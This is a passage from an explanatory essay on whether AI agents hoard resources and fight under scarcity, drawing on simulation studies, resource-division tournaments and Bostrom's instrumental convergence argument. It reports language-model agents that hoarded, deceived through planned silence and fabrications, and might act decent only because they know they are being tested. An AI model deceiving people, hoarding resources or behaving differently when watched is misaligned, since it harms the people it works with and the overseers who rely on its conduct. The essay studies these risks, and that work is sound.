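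In the simulation, isolationists watched their neighbours for a while and then offered to cooperate with those that seemed harmless. When news took several rounds to arrive, militarists that found an equal or stronger civilization armed themselves before attacking. This gave the target time to arm or find allies, but a target that stayed peaceful fell further behind.

### Does hoarding pay?

The clearest case of hoarding by a recent model comes from *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could talk freely. The researchers gave them goals as part of a story and said nothing about deception or strategy. Each group's goals were aligned, competing or mixed.

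Across 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round, competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. They sent a smaller share of deceptive messages than aligned agents did, 22 percent compared with 29 percent, but this doesn't mean they were more honest. Agents that planned a deception in advance usually deceived by keeping quiet, and 61 to 93 percent of the rounds with a planned deception contained no deceptive message. Fabrications became two to seven times more common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's supplies ran down.

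Shi and colleagues therefore show that an agent with competitive goals may start hoarding without being told to. But they assigned those goals, so the study can't show that an agent with a harmless goal would hoard. The aligned agents' deception is a separate worry, because it means shared goals don't guarantee honesty.

In *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, Chris Santos-Lang tested whether hoarding is a good strategy. He ran tournaments between computer programs that had to divide scarce resources, much as Robert Axelrod had done for the prisoner's dilemma. A program that took turns won, and hoarding backfired against advanced turn-takers. Santos-Lang concludes that this refutes Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would have reason to hoard.

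Taking turns can beat hoarding when clashes destroy the resource, but it might not when the resource survives and one agent wins most clashes. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 10 in every round, and they ruin it if both claim it. Agents that take turns average 5 a round. A hoarder that claims every prize gets nothing once its rival does the same. But if a clash doesn't ruin the prize and the hoarder wins 90 percent of clashes, it still averages 9 a round.

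Bostrom was worried about a situation in which one agent is much stronger than the rest. A tournament between equally powerful programs can't rule out hoarding in that case. It also can't show that every hoarding strategy would lose, since the winner has beaten only the programs that took part. Santos-Lang has published his software so that others can enter better programs. His result still counts against the wider claim that scarcity makes hoarding the best strategy for everyone.

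### From games to real resources

Small changes in wording can make a language model look greedy or restrained. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in games of this kind, and found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions. Even so, their method could use a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to account for about half of the variation in its choices in new ones. A company could use such tests to compare models before deploying them, but the tests would have to include the instructions the models would receive in use.

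Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about the situations researchers put them in. A GPT-5 agent in Chupilkin's game justified its attack by calling it "risk-dominant", a term from game theory. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, a militarist civilization named after Liu's trilogy explained its preparations for war by referring to "this dark forest universe". When such agents behave as a theory predicts, they may be repeating the theory rather than confirming it. The apple gatherers of 2017 were not trained on text, so their aggression is better evidence that scarcity itself can lead to conflict.

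The stakes are also imaginary, since a language model loses nothing outside the game when its lake runs dry, and it may recognize that it is in an experiment. This could make it more reckless than it would be with real resources, or more careful to appear decent. Short games also distort behaviour, because agents that know a game will end after ten periods have less reason to protect a relationship, but also little time to gain enough power to dominate the others.

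Unlike points in a game, real money and computing power are things an agent can save and use for almost anything. According to the instrumental convergence argument, this is why agents would want them. Researchers could test that argument better by giving agents a series of unrelated tasks, letting them keep what they gathered from one task to the next, and offering them more than any task required. The researchers could then see whether the agents took the surplus, and whether they still took it when other agents needed it.
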